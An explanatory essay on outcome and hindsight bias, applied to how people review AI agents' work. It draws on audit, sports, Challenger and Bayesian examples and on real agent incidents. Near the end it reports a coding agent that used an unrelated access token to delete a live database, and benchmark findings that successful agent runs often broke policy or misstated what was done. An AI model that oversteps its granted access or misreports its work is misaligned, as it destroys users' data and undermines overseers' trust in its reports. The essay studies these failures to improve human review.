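The gap in the replication is about 0.96 standard deviations, close to the 1.10 for the physician in Aiyer and colleagues' bypass replication. When Sam found nothing, the seniors saw less benefit in the time he spent and were more likely to call it "lost time" than a "normal cost" of an audit. The effect persisted despite several attempts to remove it. According to IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, it appeared even when the evaluators had approved the extra work themselves.

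Brazel and his coauthors describe these results as a penalty for checks that find nothing. But neither experiment had a no-outcome control, and a rating of 1.65 is still above "met expectations". The seniors may have rewarded Sam for finding something rather than marked him down for finding nothing.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments with practicing auditors to separate these possibilities, isolating the effects of the decision to investigate, its result and the budget overrun. Supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but did not penalize those who found none, even when they went over budget. This conclusion appears in a conference abstract, and in August 2023 co-author Stefaniak's CV still listed the paper as under review at a journal. If it holds up, the gap in the 2016 study is real but reflects a reward for finding a misstatement rather than a penalty for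 finding none.

If supervisors give bonuses for discoveries, an auditor who carefully checks accounts that turn out to be in order will fall behind a colleague whose red flags happen to lead to a discovery. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues found that auditors in the field expect the result to influence their superiors. Rewarding fruitless checks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. North Carolina State University (2021) reports three experiments in which such a reward could make auditors less skeptical in later tasks that contained red flags. The researchers attribute this to auditors treating the reward as an unexpected gain and then avoiding risking it.

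An agent that stops to verify something is in much the same position as Sam. Before converting the customer table, it might restore the backup to a test server to confirm that the copy is usable. If the copy is fine, the engineer has waited an extra twenty minutes for no apparent benefit. She may rate the run below one in which the same check exposed a corrupted backup, or tell the agent to skip the test next time. This is an inference from the audit studies, which did not involve software or agents. The effect could be weaker for agents, because a few minutes of computing cost less than an auditor's overtime. It could also be stronger if the agent interrupts her with a question and the answer turns out not to matter.

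### Coaches and goalposts

None of these people had much to lose by judging badly. In professional sport, money and jobs depend on people's decisions, and sometimes only chance separates success from failure.

The economists Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied how basketball coaches change their strategy after a game. A team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one, so a narrow result is almost no evidence of whether the strategy was right. The data covered more than 20,000 NBA games, according to *The Blame Game*, an article in Behavioral Scientist by one of the economists. Coaches changed their starting lineup after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, according to BYU, the economists' university. They reacted to losses even when the loss was expected, and even when its causes were beyond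 the team's control.

These coaches knew their players, could judge from the whole game and were paid to win. A later study, *Replication: Do coaches stick with what barely worked?* (2023), found the pattern again in the NBA, and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although in some cases it had weakened over time.

Every game has a result, so there is no control condition without an outcome. The difference between a quarter and a third might mean that coaches are too quick to make changes after a loss or too slow after a win. BYU reports that the hasty changes made teams lose games, which suggests that coaches overreact to losses. A coach may also change the lineup to satisfy the owner or the fans, without thinking that the old one was wrong. An approver who tightens an agent's permissions after an accident may have similar reasons.

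Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied soccer players whose shots hit the frame of the goal. Of these shots, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to their article for The Conversation. They compared shots taken from within 45 centimeters of each other and found no visible difference in skill or performance between the players who scored and those who didn't.

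The scorers nevertheless received much higher match ratings from sports journalists, and their coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. Neither better play after the goal nor better expected performance in the next match explained the difference. Gauriot and Page conclude that people reward luck too much. Scorers fared better than players who missed by a few centimeters, but without a control, the comparison can't show whether the scorers gained from good luck or the others suffered from bad luck.

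A study of sacked coaches comes closer to separating the two. Jedelhauser and colleagues used five seasons of data from the five biggest European soccer leagues, and measured a coach's luck by how many of his opponents' key players were injured. These injuries make his matches easier, but he can't influence them. Because this kind of luck varies by degree, the median can serve as a baseline, with good luck above it and bad luck below.

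Clubs were more likely to dismiss unlucky coaches, especially when the team was below its target for the season. This extra effect under pressure came mainly from bad luck. The measure captures only one kind of luck, and a median is a rough substitute for a judge who doesn't know the result. Still, the finding suggests that people under pressure mostly become harsher toward the unlucky, which is less of a concern for an approver reviewing a series of successful runs.

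The studies with some kind of baseline found effects in different directions. Past successes made people more willing to risk the rover, and auditors were apparently rewarded for discoveries but not penalized for finding nothing. Bad consequences turned people against conduct they had accepted, and soccer coaches lost their jobs because of bad luck. The rover experiment is closest to the situation of an approver who sees one clean run after another, and success made its participants far too relaxed.

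### How a risky practice becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what such a series of successes can do to an organization. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

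The engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would not damage the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it did. They investigated, concluded that the damage was tolerable and went on flying, and the shuttle kept coming back. When later flights brought more damage, they compared it with what earlier flights had survived. The standard moved from "no damage" to "no worse than we have seen", and then to somewhat worse than that. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to departures from their original standard until they no longer regard them as departures.

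The same could happen with the customer table. An engineer who objected to the first migration without a backup may eventually judge the sixth by the five that went well instead of by the rule that every migration needs a backup. No study cited here has followed approvers of agents' work long enough to see whether this happens.

One objection to treating Challenger as a story about outcome bias comes from Vaughan's own book, in which the safe returns are only part of the explanation. NASA's engineers ran tests and calculations after each sign of damage and presented them in the required reviews. Vaughan also gives weight to schedule pressure and to the loss of information between parts of the organization. By her account, people were following procedures, whereas the agent in the example broke one.

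Not everyone came to regard the damage as normal, either. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, warned in writing in 1985 that the joints could cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. If the people who knew most about the joints still saw the danger, the accident may have had more to do with who was allowed to decide than with how past success had affected their judgment.

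Researchers study Challenger because it ended in disaster, which also creates a selection problem. Organizations relax many standards without a disaster, sometimes because the standards were stricter than necessary, but few people write about those cases. Calling the earlier flights "lucky" depends partly on knowing how the last one ended.

Close calls don't always reassure people, either. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. An article for safety professionals from AIHA, an American association for workplace health, says that the reassuring interpretation is much more common.

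A series of successes is evidence of safety, and the engineers weren't wrong to take it into account, but it can be weak evidence. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported that NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttles had made 24 flights without losing one. If the managers were right, the chance of such a record was 99.98%. If the engineers were right, it was 0.99^24, or about 79%. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should therefore have ended up about 56% confident in the managers' estimate, up from 50%.

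## When is it reasonable to judge a run by its result?

The shuttle's 24 safe flights justified a small increase in confidence, and the main defense of judging by results uses the same reasoning. A judge who can't see how someone reached a decision has to infer its quality from other evidence. The result is such evidence, because good decisions turn out well more often than bad ones.

Applied to the customer table, Baron and Hershey's distinction between what the decision maker knew and what the judge knows gives three classes of information:

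| Class | Who has it | In the customer table example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Information | Only the decision maker, when deciding | The agent found that the hosting company copies the database every night |
| Judge Information | Only the judge, when evaluating | The migration worked |
| Joint Information | Both | Customers were using the table, and the agent was about to convert it |

The agent did not know the result when it chose, so the result (Judge Information) helps the engineer assess the choice only as evidence about what the agent knew and the engineer does not (Actor Information). If the engineer knows only that the data is gone, a reasonable first hypothesis is that the agent made a bad decision. Baron and Hershey accept this and give space shuttle accidents as an example.

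A judge can therefore rate successes above failures without being biased. Hershey and Baron (1992) used this point to criticize other researchers in *Judgment by outcomes*. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they argued that studies of the subject had not shown that the judgments were biased. The objection could apply to the anesthesiologists who rated care more harshly when the injury was permanent. A reviewer who reads about a permanent injury may suspect a mistake that the case summary leaves out, and may be right. The objection is much weaker for the roulette gambles, where nobody could have known more than the subjects did.

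### What one success is worth

Suppose the engineer has a new agent and can see only whether each migration loses data. The agent is either careful or careless. A careful agent always makes a backup and has a 1% risk of losing data in each run. A careless agent never makes one and has an 8% risk. The engineer begins by thinking the two equally likely, which is only a round number, since a realistic figure would depend on how often successful runs conceal a flawed process. After one success, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is careless as

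0.5 × 0.92 / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%,

and after one loss it gives

0.5 × 0.08 / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 89%.

If the risk is the same in every run and the runs are independent, she can apply the rule again after each new result. The last column below combines the two kinds of agent into a forecast for the next migration.

| Results so far | Probability that the agent is careless | Risk of loss in the next run |
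|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4.5% |
| One success | 48% | 4.4% |
| Twenty successes | 19% | 2.3% |
| One loss | 89% | 7.2% |
| Nineteen successes and one loss | 67% | 5.7% |

A single success is weak evidence that an agent is careful, because both kinds of agent nearly always succeed, but a loss is strong evidence that it is careless, because careless agents lose data eight times as often as careful ones. After one loss, the engineer would need to see 29 successes in a row before she could again think the agent more likely to be careful than careless. On these numbers, the argument from missing information justifies much of people's harshness after failures, but very little leniency after one good run.

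Twenty successes cut the risk she should expect in the next run by about half. But a careless agent has about an 81% chance of losing data at least once in twenty runs, so she would probably discover its carelessness by losing customer records. She could have discovered it from the first trace by looking for a backup.

### How strongly should a loss count?

Lipshitz objected that Hershey and Baron's criticism rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". The ordinary version of this mistake is to argue that because careless agents lose data, an agent that lost data must be careless. The probabilistic version is to argue that because bad decisions often end badly, decisions that end badly are usually bad. He also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether those people are biased.

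The engineer would make this mistake if she ignored her starting odds. Suppose that only one agent in a hundred is careless. After a loss, the probability that hers is careless is

0.01 × 0.08 / (0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 7.5%,

so it is still very probably a careful agent that was unlucky. Yet the loss has raised the probability more than sevenfold. The fallacy is a good reason not to treat a bad result as proof of a bad decision, but it's no reason to ignore the result.

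An approver can also react too little to a bad result. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgments of auditors with what Bayes' rule implied from each person's own prior beliefs. People overreacted to the bad outcome when negligence was fairly improbable by that rule, and underreacted when it was fairly probable. Peecher and Piercey call the underreaction reverse outcome bias. They had predicted this pattern from prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

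If the pattern holds for agents, an engineer's estimate after a loss will tend to be too high when it should be 7.5% and too low when it should be 89%. A procedure that simply weakens the effect of bad results could then make some judgments worse. The comparison covered adverse outcomes, so it provides no evidence on whether people infer too much from a success.

### Paying people for results

Economists have approached the same problem by asking how to pay someone whose work you can't watch. In *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), an employer hires a worker who chooses how hard to work. The employer sees only the payoff, which depends on effort and chance. The worker dislikes effort, so a flat wage gives him no reason to try hard. He also dislikes risk, and pay that depends on results exposes him to risk that the employer might bear more easily.

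Let f(x, a) be the probability density of payoff x when the worker's effort is a, and let fₐ be the rate at which that density changes as effort increases. To encourage effort, the best contract departs from ideal risk sharing in line with the ratio fₐ/f, after allowing for how much each side dislikes risk. The ratio is positive for payoffs that become more likely with effort and negative for those that become less likely. Holmstrom reads it as a measure of how strongly one would infer from the payoff that the worker did not do what he was supposed to.

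He adds that this reading isn't quite accurate. The employer in the model knows the contract and can work out what a rational worker will do, so she learns nothing about the worker's effort from the payoff. She pays by results to give him a reason to work.

Suppose the employer can also obtain a second signal y, such as a supervisor's impression. Holmstrom's main result is that y can make both sides better off unless the joint density has the form

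f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

When it does have this form, effort appears only in the part that doesn't contain y, so someone who knows the payoff x learns nothing more about effort from y. Statisticians then call x a "sufficient statistic". In every other case the signal is worth using if it costs nothing to obtain and use, however noisy it is, even if it comes from casual supervision.

This is the strongest general argument for considering results, but it also limits when they should count. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström advises against basing pay on information that reveals nothing about the worker's choice. If the employer can verify the choice itself, he recommends a fixed wage.

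Brownback and Kuhn's die game shows the harm in counting luck when the employer can see effort exactly. When an employer took a dollar from a worker who had bought fewer than the maximum four extra numbers, the worker bought 0.12 more in the next round on average. Taking a dollar from a worker who had already bought all four was counterproductive, because he then bought 0.19 fewer on average.

Only part of this applies to software. An AI agent working in a company's database earns no wage, and the engineer doesn't have to compensate it for bearing risk. When she widens its permissions, she is making a forecast rather than designing a reward. But she can still use the test for whether a signal is informative about a choice once she knows everything else.

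An informative signal may still be too weak to change a decision. Holmstrom notes that if an employer can use only simple kinds of contract, an informative signal may not improve any of them. An engineer often has only two options, to let the agent work unsupervised or not, and lowering her estimate from 50% to 48% will rarely change which one she prefers.

Holmstrom also discusses ways to reduce monitoring. One is to investigate only when the result is bad, which he says is common in practice. But if the engineer opens a trace only after a loss, she will leave 92% of a careless agent's runs unread. Another is to check at random. If she opens each trace with a probability of one in five, then over twenty runs she has a 99% chance of opening at least one, and she can find the missing backup in a run that went well.

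### When the trace shows the choice

Suppose the engineer reads the full trace of a successful migration and sees that the agent made no backup and had no reason to think one unnecessary. The choice and the grounds for it are now Joint Information, known to both her and the agent, and she would know them equally well if the migration had failed. In Holmstrom's terms, the trace is a sufficient statistic for the choice, which means she learns nothing more about the choice from the result. Any further credit she gives for the success is therefore outcome bias.

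An approver can easily go on counting the result anyway. Brownback and Kuhn describe a model in which the employer treats the worker's effort and the roll of the die as two independent pieces of evidence about the worker, although the roll adds nothing once the effort is known. An approver does much the same if she marks a run down for the missing backup and then partway up again because the migration worked, though she may feel that she is weighing all the evidence.

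She may still learn something about the risk from the success, just as a draw from Baron and Hershey's mystery deck is evidence about the cards in it. If the 8% comes from thousands of similar migrations, one more success hardly changes it. If it was a guess, a series of successes without a backup is a reason to lower the estimate for future migrations. The lower estimate would not change her rating of the earlier ones, because the agent could not have known those results when it skipped the backups.

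### Gaps in the trace

Few approvers will have a trace that removes all doubt about how the agent worked. Suppose that the logging system records only 90% of the backups that agents make, and never records one that didn't happen. The engineer again starts with a 50% probability that the agent is careless, and finds no backup in the trace. A careless agent's trace never shows a backup, and a careful agent's trace lacks one 10% of the time, so the probability that the agent is careless rises to about 91%. If she then learns that the migration worked, the probability falls to about 90%.

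The result is relevant again, but it barely offsets what she found in the trace. It would matter more if the log missed most backups, but then she would do better to look for the backup file than to reason from the result. The result also matters more when the trace lists the agent's commands but not its reasons, but she can ask whether the hosting company makes nightly copies instead of inferring it from the success.

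Baron and Hershey say that judging by results is especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive the judge about what they knew. An engineer who distrusts the run report can inspect the customer table. But judging by the result helps only if she sees it for herself. In another version of the die game, workers could choose whether to show the employer the roll before the employer decided on a punishment. They were nearly twice as likely to reveal a win as a loss, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal the result. If an agent's run report is also more likely to include successes than failures, a success she knows only from the report is weaker evidence than one she has checked.

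### Runs that are not alike

The figure of 19% after twenty successes depends on all twenty runs being equally risky. If the agent had instead converted twenty small test tables, where a careful agent has a 1% risk of losing data and a careless one has 1.5%, twenty successes would lower the probability of carelessness only from 50% to about 47%. That is little more than a single success on the customer table would lower it. A long record on easy work is a poor basis for permitting hard work, because carelessness seldom affects the result of easy work. Baron and Hershey likewise limit learning from results to sequences of similar decisions. If the developer replaces the model behind the agent, the old record may no longer apply.

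Conditions outside the agent's control can also differ between runs. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a natural disaster destroys a crop, and the farm workers should not be held responsible for the loss. According to a Nobel Prize (2016) background article, a manager whose pay depends only on her own firm's share price will gain or lose from changes in the wider economy. Other firms' share prices therefore help in judging her work, even though she can't influence them. An engineer whose migration fails can likewise check whether other migrations failed that night. If the hosting company's network was down and every migration failed, the failure is little evidence that her agent was careless.

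### Successes that nobody checked properly

Suppose, finally, that the engineer's test catches only half of the migrations that lose data. The rest are silent defects and count as successes. A careful agent now passes 99.5% of the time and a careless one 96%. After twenty passes, the probability that the agent is careless is about 33%, compared with 19% when the test caught every loss.

The passes are also weaker evidence that the tables are intact. If the agent is careless, there is about a 57% chance that at least one of the twenty migrations that passed has lost data. If the test missed every loss, both kinds of agent would always pass, and her estimate would stay at 50% after twenty passes.

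## What does hindsight bias add when a run is reviewed afterwards?

In the calculations so far, the engineer knew the odds, but a real approver isn't given the 8% figure. If she opens the trace after the migration, she has to estimate how risky it was to skip the backup when she already knows whether the company lost data. Hindsight bias can distort that estimate, so even an approver who wants to judge only the process may judge it by the wrong odds.

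### One war, four endings

In the 1975 experiments, Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know. One described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave and used to fighting in the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to the plains. The students then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to four possible endings.

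One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with one extra sentence about how the war had ended, and each of these groups got a different ending. With 20 students in each group, the average probabilities were:

| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
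| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four groups had read a false ending, and those endings also raised the estimates. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In every comparison, students who had read an ending rated it more likely than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of those who had read an ending called it certain.

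The students may have sensibly revised their estimates because the ending taught them something, such as how badly mountain warfare suited the British. Fischhoff therefore gave 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Being told an ending still raised its estimated likelihood by 9.2 points. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the ending, and for them the increase was 8.7 points. An approver attempts much the same thing when she imagines herself in the position of a colleague who let an agent proceed the day before.

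The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated each fact in the account on a seven-point scale for how relevant it was to the result. The fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.78 among students who read that the British had won, 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those who read no ending. The remark that the campaign was "not glorious" averaged 5.89 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won and about 4.5 in the other two groups. These are two of the clearest examples among twelve facts, but Fischhoff found the general pattern in every version of the experiment.

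### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into memory distortion, a sense of inevitability and a sense of foreseeability. They consider the evidence for this division sparse, but the division is useful because the three can affect an approver differently.

In memory distortion, people misremember their own forecast. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had for events they believed had happened. An engineer who clicked "allow" probably didn't write down an estimate of the risk, so she has nothing to check her memory against.

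Inevitability is the belief that an event had to happen. Roese and Vohs report that this belief grows when people find a simple causal explanation, and that even a surprising result can seem inevitable once they have explained it. A run report often gives such an explanation because it reduces a long run to a few steps leading to one result. The report might therefore make a success look more certain than it was, but this is an inference from studies of other kinds of stories.

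Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the event oneself. Some studies find less of this form of hindsight bias after bad results, and others find more. Roese and Vohs discuss one explanation, which is that people protect their self-esteem. Someone who was in control says that nobody could have seen the failure coming, while a bystander says he knew it would happen. If so, the engineer who approved the migration may find the data loss unforeseeable, while a colleague who reads the trace a week later may find it obvious.

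A good result can also make people overrate their own judgment. In an experiment by Bradfield and Wells, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had had an affair. Those who learned that they had guessed correctly were more likely to report paying close attention to the relevant information, and later rated themselves as better at understanding people. An approver might likewise believe after a successful run that she reviewed it more carefully than she did. That would matter when she decides whether to widen the agent's permissions.

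People should still use what a result has taught them. Roese and Vohs give the example of a tumor that is unmistakable on a recent X-ray but not visible to the unaided eye on an earlier one. The patient's current physician should use the recent X-ray to plan treatment, but it would be unfair to blame the earlier physician for not knowing what only the later image showed. Similarly, after a data loss, the engineer can reasonably demand more checks next time without claiming that her colleague should have foreseen the loss.

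### How large is the effect?

Two meta-analyses found a fairly small average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the result and the judged probability, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.35 if the groups are of equal size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that someone who knows the result would give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time.

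Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and for case histories, which are more like a run under review. They also found smaller effects for good or bad results than for neutral ones. An approver's bias could therefore be below the average, although neither meta-analysis covered agent work.

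It's unclear whether experience reduces hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with the task. But according to Roese and Vohs, a later meta-analysis used a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation between expertise and the bias.

Recent attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the version in which Fischhoff told people to answer as if they didn't know the ending. They found an average effect of 0.60 among 890 participants. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), a preregistered study, Seda and colleagues repeated the same version with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was only 0.12. A 2024 study by Pinto also failed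 to replicate the effect, but its topic and reported result are so similar to those of Seda's study that it may describe the same data.

One failed replication doesn't outweigh about a hundred studies, particularly as the bias has appeared in many other tasks. But it is a good reason not to assume that the 10.8 points from 1975 apply everywhere.

### A flood, judged before and after

An approver usually has to decide whether somebody should have taken a precaution, and a shift in a probability estimate matters only if it changes that decision. Kamin and Rachlinski (*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 1995) tested whether hindsight changes such decisions by giving 76 Stanford undergraduates a case about a drawbridge in Duluth.

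The river is frozen in winter, so the city would need a bridge operator then only to prevent floods. Ice or a loose boat could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. Under a common legal test for negligence, a precaution is required if it costs less than the damage multiplied by its probability. The operator is therefore worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%.

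The students listened to about half an hour of mixed testimony. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, and another recalled four or five cases in 40 years.

Some students heard the testimony at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. Others heard it at a trial, after a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

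| Setting | Students who thought the operator was required |
|---|---|
| Planning meeting, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial, after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Trial, with added instructions about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Most students at the trial called the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of the students at the planning meeting would have made. Students at the trial also estimated a higher chance of a flood. The added instructions made almost no difference.

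Baron and Hershey noted in 1988 that nobody had shown that hindsight bias changes how people judge a decision. This experiment comes close to showing it, because students were supposed to base their verdict on the probability of a flood. But a student could also have decided that the city was to blame and then chosen a probability above 10% to match. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge this possibility, because students who reached the same decision gave similar estimates whether or not they knew about the flood. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, an article on negligence law, describes outcome bias as the assumption that people who cause accidents have been careless. That assumption could have produced the same verdicts.

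A trial also encourages people to assign blame, unlike a planning meeting, and the students made their decisions alone rather than as a jury. We can't tell from the experiment which students had the better estimate, because people may underestimate a disaster that hasn't happened yet. No group judged the city after a winter without a flood, so we don't know whether a good result would have made the operator seem like a waste of money.

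### The same risk after a success and after a loss

In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. An effect of that size could shift the engineer's risk estimate for the customer table in either direction. The odds of losing data are 8 to 92, a risk of 8%. If she learns that the company lost data and doubles those odds, she will put the earlier risk at about 15%. If she learns that the migration worked and doubles the odds of success, she will put it at about 4%.

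Suppose losing the data would cost $100,000, and any one of three precautions would have prevented the loss. Without a precaution, the expected loss is $8,000 at the true risk. At the risk the reviewer perceives, it is about $4,000 after a success and about $15,000 after a loss.

| Precaution | Cost | At the true risk | As judged after a success | As judged after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a backup | $50 | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
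| Closing the site during the migration | $5,000 | Worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |
| Paying a specialist to supervise | $10,000 | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |

Hindsight changes the engineer's verdict on the two expensive precautions, but not on the backup, which is worth making as long as the risk is above 0.05%. After a success, she would excuse an agent that wrongly left the site open, and after a loss she would condemn a colleague who had reasonably decided against the specialist. If an approver excuses a missing backup because the migration worked, then probably either the result is affecting her rating directly or she hasn't thought about the odds at all, rather than just misjudging them.

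The 4% is less certain than the 15%. Before learning the ending, Fischhoff's students gave the endings average probabilities between 6.3% and 44%. That range includes the 8% probability of a loss but is far below the 92% probability of a success. The less likely an ending was, the more its odds rose when students learned of it, so the odds of an ordinary success may less than double.

Warnings in a trace are also easy to misjudge once the result is known. Imagine 1,000 migrations without a backup, of which 80 lose data. The agent expresses some doubt about the live database in half of the runs that lose data and in a tenth of the others. That makes 40 warnings before a loss and 92 before a success, so about 30% of the runs with a warning lose data. A reviewer who opens traces only after losses will see the 40 and none of the 92, and the warning will look like a clear prediction. An approver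 who mostly sees successes will come across the 92 and may start to treat such warnings as noise. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

### A deleted database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers courses. Early in 2026 he was moving another of his websites, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service. His newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes a plan to move gradually and switch the main domain only after everything worked. Claude Code did much of the work through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases.

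During the work, the agent deleted the live DataTalks.Club system, including a database with two and a half years of records. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data in about a day. The press accounts and his post make it possible to separate what he could have known when he gave the agent access from what he learned later:

| Knowable when he gave the agent access | Known only later |
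|---|---|
| Terraform can delete a whole system as well as create one | The agent would delete the live system when it was supposed to clean up duplicates |
| Both sites would share the same infrastructure, and Claude had advised against this | The deletion would also remove the snapshots he was relying on as backups |
| The agent would apply changes before he had read Terraform's plan for them | Amazon would be able to restore the data |

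Some facts don't fit into either column. According to Fortune (2026), the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev didn't know about the mistake, but he might have discovered it by reading the plan. He could also have checked in advance whether the snapshots would survive if everything else was deleted. A fair reviewer has to ask whether such checks were reasonable at the time, not just whether they would have prevented this accident.

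The left column alone justifies some criticism. Reading a plan takes little effort, and skipping it risks losing a database, which would be just as true if the move had gone well. In a discussion that dsr12 (2026) opened under the title *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, one reader called it "insane" to look at the plan after the changes had started. The criticism is sound, but the readers who made it knew about the deletion, and no comparable group judged the same choices without knowing, so we can't tell how many would have objected to a successful move.

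Claude's advice against sharing infrastructure is harder to judge fairly. Tom's Hardware reports that Grigorev didn't think separate setups were worth the hassle or cost. After the deletion, the advice can easily look like a warning about this accident, but it was much less specific than a prediction that the agent would delete the infrastructure. If the move had worked, it might have looked overcautious. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a chain of small decisions that sounded reasonable, made by someone who knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

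The accounts also emphasize different causes. Fortune points to the laptop, and Tom's Hardware to improper supervision. In the OECD's database of AI incidents, the entry *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) has a summary, labeled as AI-generated, that lists overreliance and insufficient safeguards as causes. These explanations are compatible, but a reviewer who settles on one can make the accident seem more predictable than it was. Roese and Vohs call this myopia and warn that people tend to stop at the first plausible cause.

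In another deletion that spring, the danger was less visible to the person in charge. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it then found an access token unrelated to the task and used it to delete the live database. The token gave it authority over everything the company kept with its hosting provider. Crane could in principle have known that the token existed, but approving work in a test environment doesn't show the approver that fact the way a Terraform plan, even an unread one, shows the changes it will make.

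## How often does a successful agent run conceal a flawed process?

Accident reports can't show how common flawed successes are. Grigorev and Crane wrote about their agents because databases were deleted, and they would have had nothing to report if the same agents had happened not to delete anything. The frequency matters because leniency after a success does harm only when the process was flawed. An approver who judges by results will seldom go wrong if one success in a thousand conceals a flawed process, but will often accept bad work if one in four does.

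Researchers have estimated how often this happens by grading how agents worked in runs that passed a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring). Their estimates range from under 1% to 78% of successful runs, largely because they define a flaw differently.

### Customer service with a rulebook

Cao and colleagues used τ-bench, where an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop under a written policy, and a language model plays the customer. The benchmark mostly checks whether the database is in the right state at the end. The team ran three models four times on each task, and then put each run through six yes-or-no checks:

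- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A success that fails even one check counts as corrupt.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks passed | Share of successes flagged |
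|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |

Someone choosing between Kimi and Mistral for the shop would prefer Mistral on results alone, and Kimi after the checks.

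GPT-5, one of the three models under test, labeled the runs. The researchers read all 131 successful airline runs that it had flagged and confirmed violations in 124 of them, or about 95%. This check covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, and the true rates could be higher than those in the table.

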